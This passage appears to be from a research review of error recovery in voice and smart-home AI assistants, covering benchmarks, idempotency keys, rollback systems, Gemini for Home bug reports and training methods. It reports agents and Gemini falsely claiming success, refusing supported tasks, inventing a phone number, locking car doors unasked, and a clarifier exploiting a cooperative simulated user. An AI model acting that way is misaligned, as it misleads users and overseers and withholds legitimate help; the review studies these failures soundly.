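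One recording shows how a correction can arrive too late. The speaker changed the destination from Rome to Milan and the date from 1 June to 3 June. Gemini Live 3.1 sent its first call, with Rome as the destination, 2.27 seconds before the speaker finished. The chained system also used Rome, because its speech recogniser had already settled on the first version of the sentence. GPT-Realtime waited and got both details right.

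This test rewards waiting rather than undoing a mistake, because a system that searched for Rome and then for Milan would fail for making an extra call.

Other speech tests have the same gap. In *VocalBench-DF* (2025), the speaker asks for the capital of Italy and then says they meant France, so there is nothing to undo. *IHBench* (2026) describes a caller who interrupts an insurance claim to replace a home address with a work address. The agent has to take in the new address and resume at the right step. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that vendors' statements that their voice agents already handle cancellations and refunds are not an independent evaluation of rollback.

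There is therefore little evidence about corrections that come after an action. MIST includes them, but its final-state score can miss cases where the assistant skips a revert. None of the speech tests measures how often an assistant restores a device it changed by mistake.

### When the confirmation gets lost

Researchers have studied recovery from faults in far more detail than undoing mistakes. A user can see that the wrong lamp is on, but the assistant has to notice by itself when a connection fails halfway through a command. The hardest case is a lost acknowledgement, where the service carries out the command but the confirmation never arrives. This looks the same to the assistant as a command that never reached the service.

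Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, published in October, ran every task twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with a lost acknowledgement. Let $C_i$ be 1 if the agent completed pair $i$ without the fault, and $F_i$ be 1 if it completed the pair with the fault. Their main measure is

$$\text{conditional recovery} = \frac{\sum_i C_i F_i}{\sum_i C_i}$$

which leaves out tasks that the agent couldn't do anyway. To count as a recovery, a run had to achieve the goal without duplicating anything.

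The main study had 2,880 pairs of runs, built from 12 business workflows such as renewing a subscription or making a wire transfer. Agents completed 83.54% of the runs without the fault. In the pairs where they did so, they recovered in 46.72% of the runs with the fault. When the recovery method was only to resend the failed call, up to three times, 53.33% of runs produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge.

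Those runs used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. Sah and colleagues then repeated the experiment with two newer ones:

| Model | Success without the fault | Recovery with simple retries | Runs with duplicates under simple retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two small Llama models | 83.5% | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.7% | 21.1% | 65.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.7% | 21.9% | 51.3% |

These results don't establish that newer models recover worse. With only 12 workflows, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's recovery rate runs from about 3% to 44%. The duplicates also came from retries that were part of the recovery method, so they show the effect of blind repetition rather than what a model would choose to do.

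Strong models do much better when they can choose how to respond to a fault. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) gave nine recent models this choice in six simulated services. When a confirmation was lost but the agent could check the result, leading models instructed to act exactly once duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before trying again. Weaker models duplicated it in 18%.

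### Idempotency keys

A service can make repetition safe by recognising a command that it has already carried out. It does this with an idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended action. For a pet feeder, it would work like this:

1. The assistant's software creates a key, say A17, for "dispense one meal" and sends both to the feeder's service.
2. The service looks up A17, doesn't find it, releases the meal, and stores the key with the result.
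3. The confirmation gets lost, so the assistant sends the command again with the same key.
4. The service finds A17 and returns the stored result without releasing another meal.

Steps 2 and 4 happen on the server. If the service ignores the key, it treats the second command as new and the pet gets two meals. In UndoBench, the key method attached a key to every call that changed something, but only three of the 12 workflows had a service that tracked keys. Those three had no duplicates and recovered every time. Three others avoided duplicates for other reasons, such as a database that rejected a second copy. In five of the remaining six, every run with the fault produced a duplicate despite the keys.

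Sah and colleagues then added server support to all 12 workflows and retested the two newer models. Conditional recovery rose from 33.20% to 97.24%, with no duplicates. Of the 21 remaining failures, 17 happened because the model returned an empty or invalid response before calling any tool.

The software also has to decide which commands count as the same. UndoBench computes the key from the task, the tool and its arguments, so two identical calls within a task share a key. If a user with two cats asked for two separate meals in one task, the service would release only one. A key therefore has to distinguish between separate intended actions even when their commands are identical.

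### Checking before trying again

Without server support, the assistant can check whether the first attempt worked. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) puts this check in a wrapper, a layer of software between the model and its tools. After an unclear response, the wrapper waits briefly and reads the state. If the intended effect is there, it reports success. If not, it resends the command with the same key. If the reading is inconclusive, it doesn't resend.

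Tests of the wrapper in August 2026 used one small Gemini model and two office tasks, with 25 runs per condition. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault level, the wrapper raised success from 64% to 100% and cut runs with duplicates from 72% to 20%. Every run with the wrapper passed, including those with duplicates, so the success check must have ignored duplicate messages even though the task asked for exactly one.

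In a separate test, the researchers compared the full wrapper with a version that checked but never retried. The version without retries succeeded in about 80% of runs and produced duplicates in 20%, while the full wrapper succeeded in 72% and produced duplicates in 28%. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance, but checking clearly contributed more than retrying.

Checking fails when the first command is still on its way. Suppose the feeder's command sits in a queue for 90 seconds. After 60 seconds the assistant checks, finds that no meal has come out, and sends the command again. Both commands then run. Li proves that better checking can't solve this in general. Consider an assistant that always finishes the job within time $T$ when the first command has vanished. To do so, it must send the command again by then. Now suppose that the first command is only late and runs after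 a delay

$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the time a reading takes to reflect a change. Until the assistant resends, every reading is the same in both cases, so it resends in both and duplicates the action in the second. It can avoid this only by knowing a maximum delay and waiting that long, or by using a key.

The leading models that almost never duplicated a command after a lost confirmation duplicated one in 56% of runs when the first command was late, and in 74% when the network delivered a single command twice. Accepting a key on every command that changed something cut duplicates across Li's tests from 28% to 4%. With no other change, agents used the keys in 98% of runs. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents left out the first key or changed it when they retried.

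Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

### Faults halfway through

A fault can also interrupt a command with several parts, such as a "goodnight" routine that locks the doors and then turns off the lights. Sah and colleagues tested the two newer models on four workflows, placing the fault before, during or after the change. The table shows conditional recovery.

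| Method | Before the change | During the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send again | 77.2% | 0.0% | 43.1% |
| Attach a key | 77.4% | 0.0% | 46.0% |
| Check, then send again | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

Sending a command again is safe if the first attempt changed nothing, but if it stopped partway, neither resending it nor using a key repairs the changes already made. The checking method succeeded only on a cloud-computing workflow, where it found the new service already running and went on to the next step. In another workflow, the interrupted program had left a lock file that blocked every further attempt, and the agent had no permitted way to remove it.

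### Rolling back the world and the conversation

If repairing a half-finished change is too difficult, the agent can return to an earlier point and start again from there. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, save a checkpoint whenever the model makes a decision:

$$d_t = (c_t, s_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the model's context (the text it works from), and $s_t$ is the state of the files it is working on. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses a checkpoint and writes a short summary of what went wrong. The software restores the context and files to that checkpoint, then adds the summary to the context.

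In a test of AgentRewind, which lets agents return to an earlier point in a run, researchers took 50 engineering runs that had repeatedly failed and continued each from identical copies. Agents that could only keep going forward recovered in 8% of cases, while those that could rewind recovered in 30%. AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's workspace, so it can't take back a network request or an email.

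When software restores a device to an earlier state, it must also restore the assistant's context, or the context will contain claims that are no longer true. Suppose an assistant sets a speaker's volume to 50, and its software then restores the volume to 15. If the conversation still contains "The volume is now 50", the assistant may respond to a request to turn it down a little by setting it to 45. Dokme and Heck's finding that old and new values both continue to influence a model suggests that this risk is real.

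Zhuang and colleagues removed each part of the system in turn, using GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Restores the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| Restores the context but not the files | 43.9% |
| Restores both but keeps no summary | 51.2% |

Restoring only the context did worse than never rewinding, probably because the context then described files that had since changed. Restoring only the files left the model with outdated claims and removed nearly all of the benefit of rewinding.

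The summary can bring back the same problem, because it describes events that the rollback has erased. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, therefore limit the agent's memory to the goal, lessons about how the environment works, a history of earlier attempts, and an explanation of the latest failure. The memory leaves out the current state, which the agent takes from the restored checkpoint. For the speaker, the memory could keep "50 was too loud" but not "the volume is 50".

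In simulated science experiments, agents using the model DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 69.4% of tasks with rollback alone, 70.5% with memory alone, and 76.8% with both.

### How often agents recover unaided

Most assistants have no such machinery and must notice and repair their own errors. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents using computers. Agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. The desktop and web runs came from different models and software, so the gap doesn't show that web errors are harder to repair.

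On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, though one took 78. An assistant that notices a mistake two steps later can still switch off the wrong lamp, but it is too late to stop a message or a flight cancellation.

Agents did no better when they recovered from only some errors than when they recovered from none. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. They also counted finding another route as recovery, so these figures don't measure how often agents undid their changes.

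Some agents instead give up too easily. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026), five of six open models repeated a call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases, although repeating it was the right response. The researchers had software restate the error in a new message, with a sentence on whether to retry, change the call or stop. On tasks with explicit errors, the new message raised success by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. The message made no measurable difference on another set of 24 tasks, which mixed visible failures with data that a tool had silently corrupted.

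## Failures reported in home assistants on sale

Most public evidence about failures in real homes comes from users' complaints on the discussion site Reddit, news stories based on those complaints, and manufacturers' lists of fixes. A user whose lamp stays dark has only the lamp and the assistant's reply to go on, while a researcher running a test has a record of every call and can find the step that went wrong.

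The best-documented product is Gemini for Home, which began replacing Google Assistant on Google's speakers and displays in late 2025. Google (2026) lists changes to the product in *What's new in Google Home* and warns that Gemini helps write the notes and that they may need corrections. A listed fix is good evidence that a fault existed, but the notes seldom explain the cause or give the number of homes affected.

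Complaints don't provide that number either. A fault that affects every home for an afternoon and one that affects a few homes for months could produce equally long Reddit threads. Users also can't tell which model failed. Google's notes list an upgrade to Gemini 3.1 on 5 May 2026, without naming the variant, and further model updates three weeks later. Gemini 3.1 Pro's high scores in SMH-Bench therefore can't be applied to the speakers in people's homes.

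### "Done", but nothing happened

*Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home* (McNeal, 4 September 2026) describes complaints from dozens of people whose watches run Wear OS, Google's watch software. When they asked Gemini to control a device, it replied that it had done so, but nothing happened. The first user to post about the fault had it with lights, an air conditioner, a vacuum cleaner and other devices. Most complaints came from owners of Google's Pixel Watch, and some from owners of Galaxy and OnePlus watches.

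The fault was probably somewhere between Gemini on the watch and the software that controls the home. Gemini could still control the same kinds of devices from a phone or smart speaker, so the devices and their account links were unlikely to be at fault. The Google Home app on the watch also worked, so the watch could reach the home. Speech recognition was an unlikely cause too, because Gemini apparently confirmed the action the user had requested.

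An update may have introduced the failure McNeal reported, though nobody has shown a connection. Two days before that report, *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations* (Oberoi, 2026) described a release that let users combine media and device commands, as in "Turn off the lights and stop the music".

Even with the location narrowed down this far, at least four different errors would sound the same to the user:

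| Behind the reply | Where the error lies |
|---|---|
| The model wrote no tool call and claimed to have acted | The model |
| The call returned an error, and the model ignored it | The model |
| The tool returned "success" without sending anything to the device | The tool |
| The tool returned "request accepted", and the model told the user that the job was done | Partly in each |

The first two cases resemble GPT-4.1's false claims of success in the simulated car. In the third, the model passes on exactly what the tool returned, so a better model might not help. Reading the device's state before replying could reveal the failure in all four cases, but only the call trace would show its cause. *Gemini's rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto* (Horne, 2026) reports that Google later said it had fixed the watch fault.

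SlashGear's earlier review *Can Gemini Make Google Home Less Awful?*, published before the May upgrade, found the same problem occurring intermittently. The reviewer estimated that the lights in their own home failed to respond about a quarter of the time. When this happened, Gemini often reported that it had acted. The cause could be lost network messages or a model that sometimes leaves out the call, but not a permanently broken account link, because most of the commands worked.

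When the reviewer pointed out the failure, Gemini sometimes replied that the lights weren't smart lights. The model may have invented this, or a search for the lights may have returned nothing, but a lost message to a bulb doesn't explain it. In either case, the assistant made a second false statement instead of recovering from its mistake.

Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands* that in November Google fixed rare cases in which Gemini had not set a sleep timer, which stops music after a chosen time. As with the scheduled plans in SimuHome, the first sign of this failure comes when the action is due, and by then the user may be asleep.

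### Refusals of commands that had worked

Two weeks after the watch reports, some drivers could no longer control their home devices from Android Auto, which puts phone apps on a car's screen. One driver, quoted by Horne, asked Gemini to turn on the air conditioning at home. Gemini replied that it "cannot control smart home devices through Google Maps while driving", although the feature had worked for months. Others had trouble outside Android Auto, or said Gemini refused tasks, reminders and calendar requests. One user could still give the same commands in the Gemini app, which suggests that the devices and accounts were working.

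The reply could have come from a deliberate new restriction, software that gave the model the wrong list of tools, or a rule the model made up. If the software had removed the home controls, refusing was the honest response, and CAR-bench would have counted it as correct. Google had not explained the cause when Horne's report appeared.

Some other refusals were wrong. Android Authority described a user who asked a smart display to define a word, and Gemini replied that it could only translate words into other languages. The request didn't involve a lamp, plug or account link, and Google called the refusal a bug. The model may have generated a false statement about its own abilities, or the software may have sent the request to a component meant for translation.

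The release notes confirm that such refusals also happened in homes. On 27 May 2026, Google announced that it had reduced the cases in which Gemini wrongly responded that it couldn't do a supported task, such as playing music or controlling lights. In April it had fixed several faults with notes and lists, including false claims that a list or note didn't exist. Keverenge's November report mentions another attempt to reduce refusals of complex commands. A product can have both this fault and the opposite one, needless actions, which were common in MIST.

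### Follow-ups and the word "stop"

In July, Google extended Gemini's memory of a conversation to 15 minutes across the product. Horne (2026), in *Google Home’s latest update tackles one of voice control’s biggest annoyances*, gives Google's example of a user who turns on the kitchen lights, returns a few minutes later and says "Dim it to 50%". Gemini should interpret "it" as the kitchen lights.

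Software around the model probably enforces that time limit. When an assistant can't tell what "it" refers to, the cause may be that this software left the earlier request out of the prompt, rather than an error by the model. Keeping requests for longer also leaves more time for someone to switch the lights off by hand before the follow-up.

Follow-ups continued to fail after July. On 25 November, *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) reported a fix for conversations in which Gemini occasionally lost the context. In Google's example, a user turned off the living-room lights and soon afterwards asked Gemini to turn them back on. The model may have lost track of the earlier command, or the software may have treated the second request as the start of a new conversation. In April, Google had changed how Gemini separates follow-ups from standalone commands,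 partly to reduce unnecessary questions.

The November update also fixed a fault in which Gemini said that nothing was playing when a user asked it to stop the music. Gemini wrongly concluded that there was nothing to stop, so the user couldn't stop the music by voice. The model may have ignored correct playback information, or the speaker or music service may not have reported that music was playing.

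Assistants have also misinterpreted "stop", which can mean that the assistant should stop talking, end the conversation, or stop an alarm, a timer or the music. In May, Google let users silence a spoken answer with "stop" without also stopping background music. *Gemini for Home is finally learning that 'stop' means stop* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that in October Google fixed the reverse mistake, in which Gemini took "stop" as the end of the conversation and left an alarm, timer or song running. Knowing the current state resolves many of these cases. If an alarm is ringing and Gemini is silent, the user almost certainly means the alarm.

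### Choosing the wrong device

Several fixes concern commands that affected devices the user didn't mean. Before March, "turn off the kitchen" could affect more than the lights, and a request about one room could include devices that the user had not assigned to any room. Google also restricted "turn off all lights" to the current home for people with several homes. "Turn on the lights" could miss a lamp named "Table Glow" because its name didn't contain the word "light", so Google began using the manufacturer's description of the device.

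The kitchen fault looks to the user like an action they didn't request. The fixes suggest that many of these errors began in how Google's software grouped and labelled devices. If the model is given a list with the wrong devices under "kitchen", it can follow the request correctly and still turn off the wrong thing.

Since the November update described in Keverenge's first report, Gemini can ask a follow-up question when several devices match a request, rather than guess which one the user meant. Google has published no figures on how often Gemini still guesses or asks needlessly.

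An assistant can also fail to recognize a device's name before it has any choice to make. In September, some people couldn't control lights with non-English names by voice. Google promised a fix within 24 to 48 hours, according to *Google is working to fix two more frustrating Home bugs* (Keverenge, 2026). The assistant may have misheard the names or failed to match them to the device list. Either error could make it reply that a device doesn't exist, even if the model would have handled a correctly matched name.

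### Faults outside the model

Some failures in the home are not caused by the assistant. TechRadar's *Have your Google Home smart lights stopped working?* describes lights that appeared offline in the Google Home app, although the manufacturers' own apps could probably still control them. An expired link between a user's Google account and a device maker can have the same effect. Since April, the Google Home app has prompted users to renew such links.

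In August, lights from several brands came on without being asked for people who used Google Home on iPhones and iPads, according to Android Authority's *Google Home's rogue smart light problem should now be fixed* (2026). Google announced a fix but did not give the cause. Two months later, *Google is cleaning up Home’s messiest bugs* (Schenck, 2026) listed fixes for several faults involving timers, alarms and unwanted replies.

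Reports about Amazon's assistants are much less detailed. A writer for Tom's Guide described two Echo speakers in different rooms that both carried out a request meant for one, but didn't say whether they ran Alexa+ or the older Alexa. *Google Gemini Vs. Alexa Plus* (Roepel, 2026) mentions users' reports that Alexa+ may not work well on older Amazon devices, but doesn't describe a particular failure.

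Many of these faults resemble errors from the tests, but each has a plausible cause outside the model:

| Report | Failure it resembles | Another cause that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm volume set to zero | Wrong value in a call | A faulty setting on the speaker |
| Ordinary timers confused with sleep timers | Wrong target | Misheard speech |
| "Sorry, I didn't understand" when nobody had given a command | Needless reply | A microphone that picked up background noise |
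| Routines that didn't run after an alarm | Faulty scheduling | A broken connection to the clock app |
| Lights that came on by themselves | Unrequested action | The phone app or a device integration |
| Two speakers playing the same music | Duplicate action | Both microphones heard the request |

In the last case, each speaker may have responded correctly to what it picked up. The duplicate could have occurred without either speaker repeating a command.

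### Whether Gemini for Home has improved

Users were still complaining in August that Google had not fixed "missing and broken features", according to TechRadar's *A new Gemini for Home update is rolling out*. A September poll published with Horne's Android Auto report drew 598 votes. About 17% of voters loved Gemini in the car or found it mostly good, while 47% found it too chatty and unreliable or had gone back to Google Assistant. Voters chose whether to take part, and the poll covered the whole experience in the car, so it can't measure how often home commands fail.

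By late November, some user reports were more positive. *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users* (Steele, 2026) describes a Reddit user who had expected the switch to go badly but was pleased with how quickly Gemini controlled the lights. Another user said a recent update had taken their devices from "unusable to usable", and one of Steele's colleagues also found timers and lights much faster. Others in the thread still complained of inconsistencies and mistakes.

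Grush (2026), in *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home*, also found the switch difficult at first, but even older Google speakers worked much better after the late-November updates. One cheap smart plug stopped working altogether. The cause could be a failed device integration, since most of Grush's other devices carried over without trouble.

Most of the praise in Steele's report is for speed. A light that responds sooner is an improvement, but it doesn't show that Gemini has become better at detecting an outdated reading or an ambiguous request. Faster responses may also involve less of the reasoning that helped small models in the file-lock experiments. According to its release notes, Google gave Gemini more "thinking capabilities" for notes and lists in April, and made simple device commands up to 1.5 seconds faster. Google doesn't say there whether the faster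 commands involve less reasoning.

It is even harder to establish whether Gemini for Home makes more mistakes than Google Assistant did. Assistant also had faults with lights. In July 2025, Android Authority reported that it had turned off the wrong lights for some users and responded silently to others, which Google acknowledged. Google had also been removing features from Assistant since 2024, and some people in Steele's thread suspected that it had made Assistant worse on purpose. Households can't compare the two by switching back and forth, because Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* states that a home can't return to Assistant after the change. A fair comparison would need to make the same requests in two matched homes, one with each assistant.

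## Experiments that retrain or restructure the assistant

To see whether they can reduce these failures, researchers change one part of an assistant and repeat the same test. Some retrain the model to recognise when it should ask, look something up or stop. Others use a fixed procedure around the model to make some of these decisions.

### Training on pairs of states

In *StateAlign*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B requests that lacked a value only the user could supply. The model identified the missing value in its reasoning in 95% of responses but asked the user for it in only 65%. In one case, it decided at the end of its reasoning to ask for a phone number, then called the tool with a made-up number, +1234567890. In the file-lock experiments, the same model nearly always acted in line with its reasoning, so the mismatch may depend on the task.

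To train the model out of this, the researchers took recorded steps where a call was correct and edited one condition at a time:

| Situation | Edit | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | None needed | Make the call |
| Value missing | Remove a detail the user gave | Ask the user |
| Value retrievable | Remove an earlier result, or add a lookup step | Look it up first |
| Infeasible | Remove the tool and its substitutes | Decline |
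| Finished | Add a result that completes the request | Reply without a call |

This produced about 30,000 examples, 55% of them paired with one that requires a different action. A household pair might be "Turn on the front bedroom lamp", which needs a command, and "Turn on the bedroom lamp", which needs a question. In two existing training sets, about 87% of examples require immediate action, so a model trained on them gets little training in other responses.

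Training uses two signals. One is a reward for the outcome of a short interaction that requires a call:

$$R = 0.8^{\,k-1} \times \alpha \times c$$

Here $k$ is the step at which the model makes the requested call. The factor $\alpha$ is 0.5 if the model also made extra calls and 1 otherwise, and $c$ is 1 if the model then continues or stops correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A model that asks for the missing value and then acts scores 0.8. It scores 0.4 if it also makes an extra call, and 0 if it acts before it has the value.

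The training algorithm learns by comparing several attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from this reward when all of them score the same. The other signal still works in that case, because it scores each token $y$ that the model wrote. An untrained copy of the model calculates how probable the token is in the current situation $h$ and in its partner $\tilde{h}$, given the text $p$ before it. In each case the copy also sees a description of the right course of action, $z$ or $\tilde{z}$:

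$$r = \log \pi_0(y \mid h, z, p) - \log \pi_0(y \mid \tilde{h}, \tilde{z}, p)$$

The researchers limit $r$ to the range from −1 to 1. Suppose the model's reasoning contains the word "front", and the copy gives that word a probability of 60% when the user named the front lamp and 30% when the user named neither lamp. The word's score in the ambiguous situation is then $\ln(0.3/0.6) \approx -0.69$, so training makes the word less likely there.

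The table compares the full method with training on the outcome reward alone, using Qwen3-8B and the same examples for both. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) includes tasks that take several turns, and When2Call tests the choice between calling a tool, asking a question and declining.

| Measure | Untrained | Outcome reward only | StateAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, multi-turn accuracy | 45.5% | 53.0% | 55.2% |
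| ToolSandbox, progress score | 73.4 | 76.2 | 79.3 |
| When2Call, accuracy | 66.4% | 71.0% | 72.4% |
| Tool hallucination with no tool available | 59.8% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Tool hallucination with only an irrelevant tool | 28.2% | 30.3% | 25.0% |

Training with outcome rewards alone made the model better at its tasks but more prone to hallucinate tools. The same happened with the 4- and 14-billion-parameter versions. Adding the second signal lowered the hallucination rates, but not always to where they were before training. When the only available tool was irrelevant, the 14-billion-parameter model hallucinated in 22.6% of cases after StateAlign, compared with 20.7% before any training.

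Among responses that recognised the missing value, the share that correctly asked for it rose from 68.8% to 83.2%. When the value was present, correct tool choice fell only slightly, from 97.7% to 97.1%. But LoopTool, an earlier training method without such pairs, reached 80.6% and 98.0% on the same two measures, so the pairs may account for only a small part of the improvement.

In one recorded example, a simulated car's engine would not start until the doors were locked. The untrained model reported this and asked whether to lock them. The StateAlign model locked the doors, pressed the brake pedal in response to the next error, and started the engine. BFCL counts only the second run as a success, although many drivers would want to be asked before their car doors lock. A model trained to persist after errors may therefore make more changes that the user didn't mention.

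### Rewarding questions for their information

To train a model to ask good questions, researchers need a way to score them. Information gain is the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about what the user wants. With $G$ for the user's goal, $A$ for the answer and $H$ for entropy, it is

$$I(G; A) = H(G) - \mathbb{E}_A\big[H(G \mid A)\big]$$

In the earlier example of the two bedroom lamps, both off and equally likely to be the one the user means, the entropy before any question is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The answer to "Which bedroom?" leaves one possibility and zero entropy, so the gain is 0.69. The answer to "Would you like a lamp on?" leaves both possibilities, so the gain is zero. If the user means the front lamp nine times out of ten, "Which bedroom?" has a gain of only $-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx 0.33$, because there was less uncertainty to remove.

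Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate small model, the clarifier, to put questions to the user on the agent's behalf. Calculating the gain over every possible goal would take too long, but during training the researchers know the true goal $G^*$. They write it out as a sentence of $L$ tokens and measure how much more probable the sentence becomes once the question $Q$ and answer $A$ join the conversation $x$:

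$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G^* \mid x)\Big]$$

In one example, a shop customer wanted to exchange a pair of sneakers. When the assistant asked for the payment method, the customer gave a gift card number, and the question scored 0.65. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange produced no new information and scored −0.05, which is worse than the zero for staying silent.

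In early experiments, the clarifier learned to exploit the simulated customer by repeatedly asking vague questions such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The customer was so cooperative that it responded with the next part of the goal. The researchers then trained the clarifier with a stricter customer that answers vague questions with "No, that's all."

The clarifier has 1.7 billion parameters and learned only from shop tasks. Deng and colleagues tested it with five agents on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each success rate below is the average of the shop and airline rates.

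| Agent | No clarifier | Untrained 8-billion clarifier | Trained 1.7-billion clarifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.4% | 11.9% | 17.8% |
| GLM-4-32B | 15.0% | 13.5% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7% | 15.9% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 39.6% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.7% | 34.0% | 40.0% |

Success rose by 3.7 points on average, with 1.2 questions per task and almost no increase in total steps. The gain was larger on the unfamiliar airline tasks (5.4 points) than on the shop tasks (1.4 points). However, there were few tasks, and GLM-4-32B's improvement amounts to about one extra success in each area. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the untrained clarifier did just as well as the trained one, but it asked 2.7 questions per task instead of 0.7.

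The clarifier asks questions only after the agent has called a tool, which is a more serious weakness in a home. In one airline run, the customer had a $600 budget, and it wasn't clear whether this covered the upgrade or the whole trip. The clarifier asked only after the agent had bought the upgrade. In a home, it might ask which bedroom the user meant after the agent had already turned on a lamp.

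### Rewarding questions for their results

Information gain also rewards questions about things that don't matter to the decision. Suppose the user has a favourite among eight lighting scenes for later in the evening. Asking about the scene has a gain of $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$, three times that of "Which bedroom?", but the assistant would still have to guess which lamp the user meant.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, therefore measure what a question adds to the agent's success. During training they stop a conversation at a point $h$ and run it forward several times with the same hidden user goal. In some runs the agent first asks about a chosen item $z$, such as a date or a budget, and in others it carries on as it likes, which may include asking something itself. The value of the question is the difference in average success:

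$$g(h, z) = \bar{U}_{\text{ask about } z} - \bar{U}_{\text{carry on}}$$

For the two lamps, an agent that follows the answer always succeeds and one that guesses succeeds half the time, so asking is worth $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The value is zero for an agent that ignores the answer, even though the answer contains the same information. It is also zero for an agent that would have asked anyway.

The researchers use each batch of five runs to train both a small controller and the agent. The controller learns to predict the value of a question, and the agent learns from the success of each run how to ask questions and act on the answers. The value of a question changes as the agent improves, so the controller has to keep learning. Freezing it after its initial training lowered scores by 1.3 to 6.7 points. When the assistant is in use, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value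 and asks it only if that value is above zero.

With Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average in all ten settings tested. The table compares it with ordinary outcome-based training and the researchers' own version of the information-gain reward in five of those settings. IN3 tests whether the model asks about vague requests and goes ahead with clear ones.

| Test | Untrained | Outcome reward | Information-gain reward | CLEAT |
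|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 26.7% | 42.3% | 43.8% | 63.7% |
| Airline service | 23.8% | 24.3% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Shop service | 20.9% | 27.5% | 18.0% | 32.5% |
| Telecom service | 20.0% | 24.2% | 22.1% | 24.9% |
| Asking or proceeding (IN3) | 65.7% | 66.1% | 66.7% | 84.0% |

On telecom tasks, CLEAT's advantage over outcome-based training is smaller than the variation between training runs. The advantage is substantial on other tasks, and it extended to two games that CLEAT had not trained on. The agent itself also learned most of the skill, and still scored 59.5% on travel planning with the controller switched off.

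CLEAT subtracts a penalty for each question only if the test specifies one. Otherwise a question only uses a turn, so the controller will ask even when the predicted benefit is tiny. A developer would have to add a penalty for interrupting someone with a simple request, such as turning on a light.

### Writing out the state before acting

OODA-Tool takes its name from a military model of decision-making: observe, orient, decide, act. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From State to Action*, divide each turn into those four stages:

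1. **Observe.** The model writes a record of the user's goal, the current values and where each came from, the unfinished parts of the task, and anything that has changed.
2. **Orient.** It chooses one of five modes: use a tool, ask, answer directly, recover from a failure, or finish.
3. **Decide.** It chooses the tools and their order, without filling in the details.
4. **Act.** It writes the complete call or the reply.

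Ordinary software checks each handover. If the model chose "ask" in the second stage, the software rejects any plan to call a tool in the third.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of five sizes on ToolDial, a set of about 11,000 conversations involving tools. They trained the comparison models on the same conversations to write the tool call or reply directly. All the models ran with built-in reasoning switched off.

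| Model size (parameters) | Direct | All four stages in one pass | Four separate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 78.2% | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 78.7% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| 4 billion | 80.3% | 86.1% | 87.3% |
| 8 billion | 83.6% | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| 14 billion | 90.4% | 94.1% | 94.9% |

Most of the improvement came from having the model write out the stages, even in a single pass. The structure mattered too. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to write a free-form thought before acting scored only 73.2%. Removing the second stage lowered success the most, from 83% to 66% on requests with missing information.

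With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the separate passes took 2.36 times as long as a direct answer. That delay is easier to justify for long or changing conversations, where the gains were largest, than for a simple command such as "turn on the light".

A correct record still didn't guarantee a correct action. Guo and colleagues found that even when the model had recorded the relevant state correctly and chosen the right mode, its final call or reply contradicted the record in 3.9% of turns. The rate rose to 10.7% when one stage both chose the tools and wrote the call. Mouseli and Moayedi's file-lock agents had a similar problem, because an accurate state table did not replace their reasoning.

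### Offering only suitable actions

Suresh Babu and Shukla (2026), in *GIST-CMTF*, leave the model as it is and control which actions it can see. Their software describes each tool by its preconditions, which must hold before the tool can run, and its effects, which hold afterwards. Asking the user has preconditions and effects as well. Their tests involve calendars, email and files, but the method would apply to the bedroom lamps with descriptions such as these:

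| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ask which lamp | Lamp unclear | Lamp identified |
| Read the lamp | Lamp identified | Setting known |
| Turn on the lamp | Lamp identified, setting known | Lamp on |
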